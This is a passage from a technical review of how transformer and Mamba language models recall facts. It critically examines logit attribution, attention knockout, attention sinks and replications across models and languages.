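The percentages also depend on the starting loss. Removing relation heads raised the loss by a larger percentage for "is in the country of" than for "is a product by the company of", but by a smaller absolute amount (about 3.6 versus 4.3). Each relation has 6 to 15 subjects and the table has no error bars, so moderate differences between cells may not be reliable.

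The procedure removes the same terms that DLA measures, so these results are not independent of the attributions. However, they also show the effect of competition between tokens. For example, without relation heads, countries lose their advantage over the rest of the vocabulary, so the probability of "Italy" falls even though these heads favour "Spain" about as much as "Italy".

### Whether recall is additive

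From these results, Chughtai and colleagues conclude that factual recall is additive. They set three conditions:

1. Several components independently and directly raise the mean-centred logit of the correct attribute.
2. The components differ in kind, meaning that they favour noticeably different sets of tokens.
3. Their contributions reinforce one another on the correct attribute, even if it isn't the top token of any single component.

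The residual stream is a sum in every transformer, so the contributions adding up is not evidence for the claim. The second condition is needed because two copies of the same head could also make a model more confident, and Chughtai and colleagues would not count that as additive.

The evidence for the second condition is good. The head types are defined by where the contribution comes from, which doesn't guarantee that they will raise the logits of different tokens. Yet subject heads raise the logit of the correct attribute much more than those of other attributes that fit the relation, while relation heads raise them all by similar amounts. How much relation heads raise each attribute also varies little from one subject to another.

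The third condition holds even inside a single head. On the Eiffel Tower prompt, L23H22 adds 1.229 to "French" and 1.176 to "France" when it reads from the subject tokens. The relation tokens add 0.305 to "French" and 0.416 to "France", which is enough to put "France" first. On the Colosseum prompt, however, L23H22 ranks "Italy" first from the subject tokens alone, and the other contributions mainly increase the model's confidence in that answer. The definition allows for this, but it is weaker support for the further claim that each mechanism is insufficient by itself.

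The word "independently" in the first condition is harder to justify. Chughtai and colleagues tested whether relation heads depend on the subject by inserting the outputs of the top five relation heads from one prompt into a prompt with the same relation but a different subject. For sports, performance did not fall on average. For countries, the probability of the correct attribute stayed about the same, but its advantage over the other subject's attribute shrank slightly. Relation heads in this model therefore seem to depend very little on the subject, although those in the larger Pythia-6.9b often favour the correct attribute.

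It is more doubtful that subject heads are independent of one another. In *Fact Finding*, a series of posts, Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023) at Google DeepMind tried to explain factual recall at the level of neurons. For the second post, they looked at how Pythia-2.8b recalls the sports of 1,500 athletes, who all played baseball, basketball or American football. Each prompt gave the example "Fact: Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf" and then named the athlete.

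The team measured direct effects with path patching. They replaced a head's output with its output for an athlete from another sport, but only on the path from that head to the logits, and measured how much the difference between the two sports' logits changed. Few heads or MLPs had a meaningful effect. The important heads included L16H20, L21H9 and L22H17, all of which Chughtai and colleagues had classed as subject heads for sports. Chughtai and colleagues also found that L22H17 extracts basketball but no other sport, and in the athlete study it was consistently important only for basketball players.

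But the important heads shared much of their information. L16H20 also operates at the last token of the athlete's name, where it writes information that other heads later read and carry to the final token. Much of the effect of L21H9, the second most important head, and of the next four heads came from this earlier output. DLA counts L16H20 and L21H9 as two contributions to the logit, but if L16H20 had copied the wrong sport, L21H9 would probably have repeated part of the error. When several subject heads favor the same answer, they are therefore weaker evidence of independent mechanisms than their number suggests.

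The Google DeepMind team also built a classifier for the three sports from the weights of L16H20 and the unembedding, without any training. It chose the right sport for 98% of the athletes. When Chughtai and colleagues removed the subject heads for sports, the loss rose by only 17%. This is compatible with the classifier's accuracy because the two studies measured different things. The classifier had to choose among three sports, and a head that raises all three equally has no effect on that choice. The loss depends on the whole vocabulary, including words such as "his", to which the model gives considerable weight when the prompt has no example. Chughtai and colleagues also left the mixed heads in place, and these carry subject information too.

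The sample of athletes was favourable because the team kept only those for whom the model gave the correct sport a probability above 50%. They note that this filter could still include some lucky guesses. The task also had only three possible answers, so it can't show whether one head would be enough for facts with hundreds of possible answers.

### The disagreement with selective extraction

Geva and colleagues had proposed a more selective mechanism for GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. In their account, information about the relation reaches the final token first, which then uses it to query the subject's vector and extract the matching attribute. They observed attention layers extracting the attribute in about 70% of predictions. If extraction were fully selective, attention would not extract "basketball" for a prompt about Michael Jordan's country.

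The relation can make a subject head selective only by changing where the head attends, because the head's value-output map is fixed and the subject's vectors come earlier in the prompt, so they cannot depend on the relation. Chughtai and colleagues therefore kept Michael Jordan as the subject, varied the relation, and compared the attention of several subject heads. L22H17 attended strongly to the subject in every case. The attention of some other heads varied in ways the researchers could not interpret. L17H2 attended more to the subject when the prompt asked for a country or a city, as selective extraction would predict. They found only a handful of such cases, all involving countries, and concluded that this mechanism was relatively unimportant in their examples.

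This is reasonable evidence against selective extraction as the main mechanism in Pythia-2.8b, but it does not rule it out. The published comparison uses one subject and a few heads, and it omits mixed heads, which accounted for a larger share of the logit than subject heads. A head that attends to the subject on every prompt can also be somewhat selective, since doubling its attention weight from 0.3 to 0.6 doubles what it copies.

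The choice of model probably doesn't explain the disagreement, because Chughtai and colleagues also found all three types of head in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. The level of analysis might explain some of it. Geva and colleagues describe extraction by whole attention layers, and a layer's output is the sum of its heads' outputs. If one head in a layer contributes "Italy" and "Rome" while another contributes "Italy" and "Spain", their sum favours "Italy", so the layer can appear selective even though neither head is.

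The difference affects how many facts a limited number of heads could retrieve. Chughtai and colleagues first looked for attention head superposition, in which heads work in different combinations so that a model can do more tasks than it has heads. They expected to find it if the relation determined which combination of heads extracted the fact. But the relation influenced the heads too little for that explanation to work.

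### Heads that lower the correct answer

A different experiment suggests how much a study could miss by leaving out suppressive components. In *Forbidden Facts*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) asked Llama-2-7b-chat to complete CounterFact statements truthfully but forbade it to use a particular word. The forbidden word was the correct answer in competing prompts, such as "California" for the state of the Golden Gate Bridge, and an irrelevant word in the matching non-competing prompts. Forbidding the correct answer lowered its odds by a factor of more than 1,000 on average.

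The researchers divided the final residual stream into 1,057 components: the original embedding, 1,024 attention heads and 32 MLPs. They swapped each component's output from a competing prompt into the sum for the matching non-competing prompt, then recalculated the odds of the correct answer. This measures only direct effects, as DLA does, because later components do not respond to the change. It differs from DLA in that it recalculates the normalisation and includes competition from every other token.

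Replacing the 35 most important components together, 28 attention heads and 7 MLPs, reproduced the full suppression. The 13-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of the model required 36 and 34, although they contain many more components overall. No single head accounts for much of the effect. The strongest, L18H9, reduced the odds to about 43% of their previous value, whereas all the components together reduced them to less than a thousandth.

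The heads also differed in mechanism. L18H9 and L31H27 were both among the 35 important components, but L18H9 gave an average of 57% of its attention to the forbidden word, while L31H27 gave it 0.04%. L19H13 attended to the forbidden word more than L31H27 did and had a more suppressive value-output map, yet it wasn't among the 35. A search for heads that look like suppressors would therefore have found some heads that weren't important.

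Wang and colleagues then used one of these heads, L27H29, to construct a failure. The head attends to "California" even when another word is forbidden. With the irrelevant word "floor" forbidden, the model answered "California" with a probability of 96.3%. Adding "from California" to the description of the assistant lowered that probability to 17.7% and made "San Francisco" the top answer. Inserting only the top suppressor head's output from the original prompt raised the probability of "California" to 37.3%, making it the top answer again.

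These heads respond to an explicit prohibition, which Chughtai and colleagues' prompts do not contain, so they may be unrelated to the components missing from the logit shares for Pythia-2.8b. But the experiment shows that components that lower the correct answer's logit can completely change the result of recall, so a list of the heads that raise it may be a poor guide to the model's answer.

### Differences between relations

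Popovič and Färber (2026), in *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, studied how heads represent the relation in four newer models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They trained probes, simple classifiers that take a model's internal values as input, to identify which of five relations a passage expressed. Each probe used the model's state just before the model named the second of two entities.

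Probes that used the output of each head separately were right about 90–91% of the time. Using only the part of each head's output that came from the last token of the subject lowered accuracy to about 65%. Most of the information about the relation therefore seems to come from other words, which fits the distinction between subject and relation contributions. Adding the heads' subject contributions together before training the probe lowered accuracy further, to about 60%, so the way these contributions are divided among heads also carries information.

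When the number of relations to choose from increased to sixteen, performance varied greatly between them. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 99% for "constellation" but 40% for "part of". Probes were more precise for relations where their evidence was concentrated in fewer heads, and less precise for relations with many possible answers or between entities that were also connected in other ways.

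Popovič and Färber stress that their scores explain a probe's decisions, not the model's own computation, because a probe can use information that the model does not use to predict the next word. Their results are still a reason not to generalise from sports and countries to all facts. Chughtai and colleagues chose relations with one clear answer per subject, and a loose relation such as "part of" might be spread over the heads differently.

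### Retrieval from context and recall from memory

Which heads matter also depends on where the model has to find the fact. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) examines questions whose answers appear in a long text but in different words. For example, a head may read from the words "Eiffel Tower" and raise the logit of "Yuki", the person the text associates with the tower.

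The researchers calculated each head's contribution to the answer from every source position, as in DLA by source token. A head's score is its contribution from the relevant passage minus its contribution from a typical stretch of the same length elsewhere in the text. They then disabled the highest-scoring heads by replacing each one's query with its average, so that the head could no longer adjust its attention to suit the question. Disabling 50 heads in Qwen3-8B reduced the overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones from 0.401 to 0.000. Disabling random heads had little effect.

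The researchers disabled heads whose contributions to an answer were as large as those drawn from the relevant passage but came mainly from outside it. Performance stayed close to normal. So the size of a head's contribution was not enough to predict its importance without knowing which tokens it came from.

With the high-scoring heads disabled, the models answered questions from memory, such as which country Paris is in, about as well as before. So the heads that retrieve an answer from a text, at least as a group, are not essential for recalling facts learned in training. Some heads may still contribute to both tasks, with others able to replace them when the fact is well known.

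The individual scores are also not a reliable ranking of the heads. When the researchers ranked the heads again by causal activation patching, only two of the top ten matched in Qwen3-8B and three in Gemma-3-12B. They therefore interpret the high-scoring heads as important collectively, rather than each important on its own.

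## Blocking the final token's attention to the subject and the relation

Geva and colleagues used attention knockout to test what the model would predict if its final token couldn't attend to "The Colosseum". Direct logit attribution can't show this because it describes an ordinary run of the model. They took the idea of knockout from genetics, where researchers disable a gene to find out what it does.

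### How a knockout changes the attention weights

The mask that stops each position from reading later ones works by adding a number to every attention score before the softmax: zero where the position may read and minus infinity where it may not. Because $e^{-\infty}$ is zero, a score of minus infinity becomes a weight of zero. A knockout adds more of these entries to the mask. To stop position $r$ from reading position $c$ at layer $\ell$, Geva and colleagues set

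$$M_{rc}^{\ell,h} = -\infty \quad \text{for every head } h$$

In their main experiment, $r$ is always the final token, $N$.

The softmax still produces weights that sum to one. The remaining positions therefore share the weight that the blocked positions would have received, in proportion to the weights they already had. If $B$ is the set of blocked positions, the new weight of a position $j$ outside $B$ is

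$$A'_{N,j} = \frac{A_{N,j}}{1 - \sum_{c \in B} A_{N,c}}$$

The table applies this formula to an invented head at "of" in the prompt "The Colosseum is in the country of", treating "Colosseum" as one token. For the last two rows, suppose that the head would add 10 to the logit of "Italy" if it gave all of its attention to "Colosseum". If it gave all of its attention to "country", it would add 2 to the logits of both "Italy" and "Spain". For "of" it would add 1 to both, and for any other word it would add nothing.

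| | Nothing blocked | "The Colosseum" blocked | Only "Colosseum" blocked | "is in the country" blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on "The" | 0.50 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| Weight on "Colosseum" | 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0.35 |
| Weight on "is in the" | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0 |
| Weight on "country" | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0 |
| Weight on "of" | 0.06 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Added to "Italy" | 3.26 | 1.30 | 0.37 | 3.56 |
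| Added to "Spain" | 0.26 | 1.30 | 0.37 | 0.07 |

With nothing blocked, the head adds 3 more to the logit for "Italy" than to the logit for "Spain". Blocking the whole subject removes that lead, but it also multiplies what the head reads from the other words by five, so the head now adds 1.30 to "Spain" instead of 0.26.

Blocking attention to "is in the country" makes this head add more to "Italy", because some of the freed attention weight moves to "Colosseum". If many heads do this, they will partly hide the damage from blocking the relation.

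Value zeroing cuts the same connection but leaves the attention weights unchanged. Mohebbi, Zuidema and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers*, replaced the vector that a head copies from a token with zeros. Applied to the subject in the example, this would leave the head adding 0.26 to each country rather than 1.30. Geva and colleagues say the two methods block tokens in effectively the same way. This is true for the blocked tokens, which contribute nothing under either method, but a knockout also amplifies the contributions of the remaining tokens.

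The difference between masking and value zeroing may not matter much in practice. In *Beyond the Sink Interpretation*, Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2026) applied both methods to the same two tokens in a robot-control model. The robot's success rate rose by 3.2 percentage points with masking and 2.8 with value zeroing, and neither change was clearly different from zero. But those two tokens received little attention, so masking them freed little weight for other tokens.

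The formula above is exact only at the first blocked layer. In later layers, the final token's vector has already changed, so its queries and attention scores change too. The vectors at earlier positions stay the same as in the normal run because those positions can't attend to the final token. A knockout therefore affects the prediction only through the final token's residual stream.

### The effect on the model's predictions

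Geva and colleagues blocked the final token from attending to the subject tokens, the non-subject tokens that express the relation, or itself. For each layer, they applied the block in a window around that layer, spanning nine layers in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J, a little under a fifth of each model. They measured the relative change in the probability of the attribute, using about 1,200 prompts per model.

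Blocking the final token's attention to the subject tokens in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability by up to 60%. Blocking its attention to the non-subject tokens lowered the probability by up to 35–45%, with the largest drop in earlier layers. The final token therefore seems to take in information from the relation first and from the subject later.

The same relative fall in probability can reflect quite different amounts of lost evidence. A relative fall of 60% takes a probability of 50% down to 20% and a probability of 95% down to 38%. Measured against all other tokens combined, the attribute loses about 1.4 logits in the first case and 3.4 in the second.

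Most of the subject information comes from the last subject token. When Geva and colleagues blocked attention to all but one subject token in GPT-2 XL, the model usually still made the same prediction if the remaining token was the last. If it was an earlier one, the prediction's probability typically fell by 50–100%. This makes sense because only the last subject token can attend to the whole name. With access to "Iron" but not "Man", the final token would have little information pointing to Marvel.

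An Alignment Forum post, *recall and regurgitation in gpt2*, found similar timing using causal tracing, which adds noise to the subject and restores parts of the original run. On factual prompts such as "The capital city of Wales is called", the relevant information reached the final token of GPT-2 XL at around layers 25–35. On strings the model could complete by rote, such as ".co." followed by "uk", it arrived at around layers 7–13. The post used only about 40 prompts, but its agreement with the knockout results is useful because causal tracing doesn't alter the attention mask. The late arrival of the subject information may be specific to factual recall, since rote completion doesn't require it.

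*Paths Not Taken* (2025) later repeated the knockout with prompts in several languages, and *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow* (2025) repeated it on a different model architecture.

A knockout can do damage unrelated to the blocked information, because the model never trained with parts of its attention missing. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026), a study of how models choose between labelled options, controls for this by blocking other kinds of connection in the same layers. In the factual recall experiment, the subject and non-subject blocks act as rough controls for each other, because general damage from editing the mask wouldn't explain why one block does the most damage in earlier layers and the other in later ones.

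But they are poor controls for the size of the effect, because the two groups differ in how many tokens they contain and how much attention those tokens normally receive. The 60% and the 35–45% are therefore weak evidence that the subject matters more than the relation.

### When an attention layer produces the answer

The fall in probability shows that the model needs something from the subject, but not whether this is the attribute itself or information that a later MLP uses to work out the attribute. To find out, Geva and colleagues projected each attention layer's update at the final token onto the vocabulary and took the highest-scoring token. They counted an extraction event if this token matched the model's final prediction. The calculation resembles direct logit attribution for a whole attention layer, except that it omits the normalisation and keeps only the top token.

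The extraction rate is the share of prompts with an extraction event in at least one layer. The table gives this rate for attention with different positions blocked, and for the MLPs.

| What the final token could not read | GPT-2 XL | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing blocked | 68.2% | 76.7% |
| All subject tokens | 30.2% | 27.8% |
| The last subject token | 37.7% | 41.1% |
| All non-subject tokens, including itself | 31.5% | 45.6% |
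| All non-subject tokens except itself | 42.1% | 44.4% |
| Itself | 39.4% | 46.7% |
| Everything except the last subject token and itself | 44.4% | 34.8% |
| Everything except itself | 32.9% | 24.8% |
| Everything except the first token | 0% | 0% |
| MLPs, nothing blocked | 31.3% | 41% |

In GPT-2 XL, at least one attention layer ranked the attribute first on 68.2% of prompts, and on average about two layers did so. The model also got the other 31.8% right, so on those prompts the MLPs may have produced the attribute, or several layers may each have raised its score without ranking it first. An extraction rate can't distinguish a layer that ranks "Italy" second from one that doesn't raise its score at all.

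Blocking the final token's attention to the subject reduced the rate to 30.2%, and blocking its attention to the non-subject tokens reduced it to 31.5%. The second figure overstates the role of the relation words, because this block appears to also stop the final token from attending to itself, and so to the information it has already gathered from the rest of the prompt. When the final token could still attend to itself, the rate was 42.1%.

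Geva and colleagues conclude that the critical information is concentrated at the last subject token and the final token. When the final token could attend only to those two positions, GPT-2 XL had a rate of 44.4%. That is the highest rate under any block but far below the 68.2% without blocking, so other positions matter too. The GPT-J results support the conclusion less well, because the rate in the same condition was 34.8%, lower than when all the non-subject tokens were blocked.

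When the block restricted the final token to attending to itself, the model still produced the right country for 32.9% of the prompts. It could hardly have done so if the word "of" had been its only source of information in every layer, so the block must have left some layers untouched. In those layers, the final token's vector had presumably gained enough information for later heads to copy the attribute from it.

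MLPs also extract attributes, but less often, in 31.3% of prompts. Geva and colleagues report that an attention layer had already extracted the attribute in 17.4% of these cases, and that no attention layer extracted it in another 10.2%. Taken literally, these figures leave most of the MLP extractions unexplained. If they are percentages of all prompts instead, they cover nearly all of the 31.3% and support the view that MLPs usually extract the attribute after attention has done so or when attention fails to.

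### From rank 999.5 to rank 1

To check whether attention layers only pass on attributes that already rank first in the subject's vector, Geva and colleagues looked up the attribute's rank in the vector at the last subject token for every extraction event. The average rank was 999.5, counting from 1, while in the attention layer's update the attribute has rank 1. The heads must therefore do more than copy the subject's vector unchanged, because their value-output maps move one attribute ahead of many others.

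The contrast between rank 1 and rank 999.5 is less dramatic than it looks. An extraction event requires rank 1 by definition, so that rank isn't a separate finding. Rank 999.5 is within the top 2% of a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so the attribute already ranks above most tokens when the subject's vector is projected onto the vocabulary. A few very poor ranks may also have raised the average. For example, nine attributes ranked 10th and one ranked 9,905th would average 999.5. Because such projections are approximate, an attribute could also be easy for a head to extract even when it ranks poorly.

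A second test shows that the heads depend on earlier processing of the subject. Geva and colleagues fed the attention layers earlier versions of the subject's vectors, taken from the embeddings or from layers 1, 5, 10 or 20. This reduced the extraction rate by up to 50%. Earlier versions of the non-subject vectors reduced it less, so those vectors seem to be ready very early. Most of their processing happens in the first layer. The extraction rate was 5% with the raw embeddings of the non-subject tokens and 59% with their vectors after one layer.

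### The three-step account

Geva and colleagues combine these results into three steps:

1. The early MLPs add many facts about the subject to the vector at its last token.
2. Information about the relation moves to the final token.
3. The final token uses the relation to query the subject's vector, and attention heads extract the matching attribute.

For the Colosseum prompt, this means that the vector at "Colosseum" first gains information about Rome, Italy and ancient buildings. Attention then brings "country" to the final token, and heads in the upper layers use it to pick out "Italy".

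The evidence for the first step is fairly strong, because cancelling the early MLP updates removed most of the subject-related tokens and substituting outdated subject vectors reduced extraction. The knockout also supports the second step well. The third step contains two claims, that attention heads carry the attribute to the final token and that the relation determines which attribute they carry. The extraction events support the first claim, but the second is harder to establish with a knockout.

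The two peaks would come in the same order if recall were additive, as Chughtai and colleagues propose, and the relation heads were in earlier layers than the subject heads. Blocking attention to either the subject or the relation would lower the probability of "Italy", even though the final token didn't query anything.

The fall in extraction events when the final token can't attend to the relation is also ambiguous. An event occurs only if the attribute ranks above every other token in the layer's update. Without the contributions that favour countries, "Rome" could rank above "Italy", and the event would disappear even if the heads still copied just as much of "Italy" from the subject. Chughtai and colleagues test the idea of a query more directly by comparing attention patterns when the subject stays fixed and the relation changes.

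### The first token of the prompt

Part of the drop in probability from a knockout has little to do with factual recall. Geva and colleagues found that blocking attention to the first position usually lowered the prediction's probability substantially, whatever token was there. When they repeated the main experiment without blocking that position, the largest drop from blocking the subject was 40% instead of 60%. Blocking the non-subject tokens in windows between layers 5 and 20 of GPT-J had lowered the probability by about 20%, but the drop was under 5% when the first position was left unblocked.

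The likely cause is the attention sink, the tendency of many heads to give most of their attention to the first token even when it contains nothing useful. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) found in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* that 77% of the heads in GPT-2 XL gave the first token more than 30% of their attention on average. With random tokens instead of real text, 70% of the heads did so. On the factual prompts in *recall and regurgitation in gpt2*, the final token gave most of its attention to the first token from about layer 8 onwards, except in the last layers.

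The attention sink hardly depends on which word comes first. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) traces the sink to the model's query biases, its processing of the first position's encoding, and its key projection.

Gu and colleagues suggest that a head puts attention it doesn't need on the first token. In Llama 3 8B, the vector that heads copy from this token is much shorter than those of other tokens, so attending to it adds little to the residual stream. If a head has half of its weight on such a token, blocking the token doubles the size of almost everything else the head writes. A knockout does this to every head with a sink, across several layers at once. The prediction may then suffer from outputs that are too large as well as from the missing information.

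The attention sink at the first position affects the subject and relation differently depending on word order. The subject comes first in the Colosseum prompt, but the relation comes first in "The headquarter of WWE is in". Geva and colleagues therefore split their prompts by whether the subject came first. Subject information reached the final token at the same range of layers in both sets. Blocking the relation did more damage when it came first, and the damage was spread across all the layers, as expected from an attention sink.

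Sparing the first position may overcorrect. A subject such as "Sukarno" can be a single token, and if it opens the prompt, the final token can still attend to the whole subject. A longer subject would still have its last token blocked, which matters most. The fall of 40% could therefore understate how much the model depends on the subject, while the original 60% probably overstates it. A better solution is to start every prompt with a word that belongs to neither the subject nor the relation, such as the "Fact:" that Chughtai and colleagues added for other reasons.

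The test of individual subject tokens doesn't fully fit this explanation. Predictions usually survived when the last subject token was the only subject token left unblocked, even though the block would have included the first position in any prompt that began with a multi-token subject. Either the first-position effect is weaker in many prompts than the averages suggest, or the last subject token supplies enough evidence to outweigh it.

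In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) disabled a head by letting each token attend only to itself and the first token, which leaves the attention sink in place. In the six newer models they studied, the last token of the prompt already gave these two positions between 63.9% and 79.5% of its attention on average, so blocking the other positions moves only a minority of the weight. But this intervention can't separate the subject's effect from the relation's, because it blocks attention to both.

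### The size of the window

Geva and colleagues repeated the experiment with windows of 1, 5, 9, 13, 17 and 21 layers. Both models almost always showed the same two stages, with the relation's critical layers before the subject's. The main conclusion therefore doesn't depend on using a window of nine or five layers.

The exception was a window of one layer in GPT-2 XL, where blocking the relation tokens made no significant difference. Geva and colleagues suggest that the model may process relation information over several layers. Redundancy would produce the same result, because if heads in layers 10 to 14 can all read "country", blocking one of these layers still lets heads in the other four read it. Someone who tested one layer at a time could easily conclude that the relation doesn't matter.

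Larger windows also caused larger falls, as expected, since they remove more connections. "Up to 60%" therefore describes the effect of blocking nine or five layers at once, not a fixed quantity of information. The window also limits how precisely the experiment can locate a stage. If all the important reading happened at layer 30, every nine-layer window centred on layers 26 to 34 would include it, and the results would show a broad critical region instead of a single layer.

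### Leakage around the block

A knockout blocks only the connections it covers, so subject information can reach the final token by other routes. Attention in a layer below the window may already have copied it into the final token's residual stream, or an earlier head may have copied it to a relation token, which the final token can still attend to. Geva and colleagues acknowledge this leakage and give it as their reason for blocking a range of layers rather than one.

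They add that they mainly wanted to find critical connections, and that these are critical even if some information leaks. This is a reasonable defence when the effect is large. If the probability falls by 60% despite the leakage, the blocked connections were probably carrying information that the other routes did not replace. A small effect is much harder to interpret, because the model may not need the information at that layer or may already have obtained it.

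Leakage also makes the labels less reliable. Blocking the final token's attention to the relation tokens cuts it off from everything stored in their vectors, including anything they have picked up about the Colosseum. Chughtai and colleagues found evidence that relation tokens pick up subject information by blocking those tokens' own attention to the subject. Some of the 35–45% fall could therefore come from lost subject information. The peak in earlier layers suggests that this isn't the whole explanation, but we can't tell from the knockout alone how much of the fall comes from losing subject information and how much from losing relation information.

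### Why the results don't identify individual heads

The mask in this experiment applies to every head in every layer of the window. GPT-2 XL has 25 heads per layer, so a window of nine layers covers 225 heads. The fall in probability could come mostly from one strong head or from dozens of weak ones.

Heads can also oppose one another. Suppose one head reads from the subject and adds 5 to the logit of "Italy", while another reads from the same tokens and subtracts 2. Ignoring the redistribution of weight, blocking both lowers the logit by 3, the same as blocking three heads that add 1 each. Blocking only the strongest head would lower it by 5 in the first case and 1 in the second. The combined result doesn't distinguish these cases, and in both, a head with no useful function of its own would be part of the "critical" block.

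Geva and colleagues studied individual heads through their weights rather than by blocking them. They multiplied each head's value-output map by the embedding matrix on both sides to get a table of how strongly the head would connect any input token to any output token. For 30.2% of the extraction events in GPT-2 XL and 39.3% in GPT-J, they found a head whose top ten outputs for one of the subject's tokens included the attribute. For instance, one head in layer 37 of GPT-2 XL connects "iPod" to "Apple".

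In GPT-2 XL, these connections were spread over 150 heads, mostly in layers 24–45. Seven heads each extracted the attribute for at least 10% of the prompts, and their weights contained hundreds of associations, such as Finland with Finnish and Chicago with Illinois. This makes it plausible that some heads store facts. But the table uses single-token embeddings, whereas a head in the running model reads a subject vector that many layers have already changed. A head might therefore extract an attribute the table misses, or contain a connection it doesn't use on a given prompt.

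Researchers would have to mask one of these heads alone to measure how much a prediction depends on it. The other heads could still attend to the subject, and later components could respond to the change, so the effects of masking 225 heads one at a time may not add up to the effect of masking them together.

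## The same interventions in other models, languages and prompts

The three-step account is now the standard description of factual recall, and Popovič and Färber call it a "canonical picture". But the original knockouts used only English prompts in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. Later studies blocked the same connections in newer models, in other languages and in models that don't use attention. They nearly always found that the final token depends on the subject, but their findings on the early role of the relation tokens were much less consistent.

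### Mamba, Llama and Mistral

Mamba models process text with a running state instead of attention. Each token fades the state a little and writes something new into it, and later tokens read from the state. There are no attention weights to block, but rearranging the calculation gives a number for how strongly token $j$ affects a later token $i$ in a given layer:

$$M_{i,j} = Q_i\, H_{i,j}\, K_j$$

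$K_j$ controls what token $j$ writes into the state, $H_{i,j}$ is how much of that remains by token $i$, and $Q_i$ controls what token $i$ reads. *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow* sets the product of these three terms to zero for connections from chosen tokens to the final token. Because no softmax follows, the other connections keep their strength, as they do in value zeroing.

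One study compared Mamba-1, Mamba-2 and Falcon-Mamba with GPT-2 on 672 CounterFact prompts that all the models completed correctly. It blocked access to tokens in nine layers at a time and measured the relative change in the probability of the correct token. Blocking access to the subject in the later middle layers clearly lowered this probability in every model. The Mamba models showed no special dependence on the first token and have no softmax to redistribute weight, so neither an attention sink nor amplified outputs can explain their drop.

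The results for relation tokens were different. GPT-2 depended on them strongly in the earliest layers and less in later ones, whereas the Mamba models depended on them only in later layers. When the researchers repeated the test on Llama 3 and Mistral, two newer transformer families, the pattern resembled GPT-2's. Early dependence on relation tokens therefore seems common among transformers, but it isn't necessary for recalling facts.

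The study also found that in Mamba-1, blocking information flow from the final token to itself in the last nine layers raised the probability of the correct token to nearly 1, however low it had been. The researchers don't explain this, but the model already ranked the correct token first on these prompts, so the knockout may simply have increased that token's lead.

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* also found similarities between the architectures, using a different method. The researchers replaced the subject of a prompt, for example Michael Jordan with Pelé, and then restored individual vectors from the original run. Across 400 facts, restoring the last subject token's vector in the early and middle layers of Mamba-2.8b recovered the answer, as did restoring the final token's vector in the later layers. GPT models have the same two sites. But the researchers found no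 component in Mamba that mattered only at the earlier site, as MLPs do in transformers.

A model can answer incorrectly even when the flow from the subject is strong. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) measured the size of the signal that attention heads in LLaMA-3-8B carry from the subject to the final token. In the middle layers, this signal was large for both correct answers and one class of false answers. Knockout studies that keep only correctly answered prompts can't detect this, so the pathway they identify may carry wrong associations just as well as facts.

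### Multilingual models

In *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?*, Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues (2024) tested three multilingual models. XGLM (7.5 billion parameters) and EuroLLM (9 billion) have the same basic design as GPT-2. In mT5-xl (3.7 billion), an encoder reads the prompt and a decoder writes the answer, so the researchers blocked the decoder's attention to the encoder.

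The researchers used only facts that a model recalled correctly, so the number of prompts varied widely by language. EuroLLM recalled 2,332 facts in English but 308 in Korean, and XGLM recalled 1,812 in English but 213 in Ukrainian. Languages with too few examples were excluded. For the rest, the researchers blocked attention in about 18% of the layers at a time and measured the relative change in the answer's probability.

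In all three models, the final token depended most on the subject in the later layers, and the patterns were fairly similar across languages. The non-subject tokens did not follow the order found in GPT-2 XL. In XGLM, blocking them did the most damage in the early layers but still did some through the final layers. In EuroLLM and mT5, the damage peaked once in the early layers and again in the later ones. Fierro and colleagues conclude that this test alone can't show how relation information reaches the final token.

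The researchers took the final token's vector from one prompt and inserted it into another at the same layer. If the vector comes from "The capital of France is" and the model completes "The language spoken in Germany is" with "Berlin", the vector encoded that the answer should be a capital but did not yet contain "Paris". Across 1,000 pairs of prompts, the models often gave this kind of answer when the researchers inserted the vector at intermediate layers. When they inserted it at later layers, the models gave the first prompt's answer, which would be "Paris" in this example.

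This is better evidence than the knockout that the relation reaches the final token before the attribute does. But like the knockout, it is compatible with both selective extraction and additive recall.

Fierro and colleagues also inserted English vectors into prompts in other languages and found that XGLM and EuroLLM encode the relation at the final token before they encode the language of the answer. This may partly explain the second peak in EuroLLM, because the non-subject words indicate both the relation and the answer's language, and blocking them would remove both kinds of information.

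The multilingual models also differed in how they extracted the attribute. In XGLM and EuroLLM, MLPs extracted it in most languages, often when no earlier attention layer had, but attention dominated in English. In mT5, the decoder extracted it mostly through attention to the prompt.

### Which tokens count as the relation

Geva and colleagues treated every token outside the subject and the final position as part of the relation. *Paths Not Taken* instead marked the relation words by hand. In its prompt "The official currency of Brazil is called the", it marked only "currency". The broader definition would also include "The", "official", "of", "is" and "called".

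Suppose the final token in one attention head gives 0.55 of its attention to the opening "The", 0.15 to "currency", 0.15 to "Brazil", 0.05 to itself and 0.10 to the other words combined. Blocking everything except the subject and the final token removes 0.80 of the attention, so the weight on "Brazil" rises from 0.15 to 0.75. Blocking only "currency" raises it to about 0.18. The broad block also removes the attention sink on "The", so a fall in the answer's probability could have little to do with the relation.

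More information can leak under the narrow definition, because earlier heads may have copied information from "currency" to "called", and the final token can still attend to "called".

With the narrow definition, the researchers blocked six layers at a time in Llama-3.2-3B, which has 28. Their full set has 2,862 prompts in English and five other languages, but they don't state how many they used for this test. For both English and non-English prompts, blocking either the subject or the relation within layers 10–20 greatly reduced the answer's probability. This confirms that the marked words matter, but it doesn't reproduce a clear sequence in which the relation comes first.

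The definition alone may not explain the difference from GPT-2 XL, because the model and prompts also changed. Comparing the two definitions on the same model and prompts would be a simple way to settle the question, but none of these studies does this.

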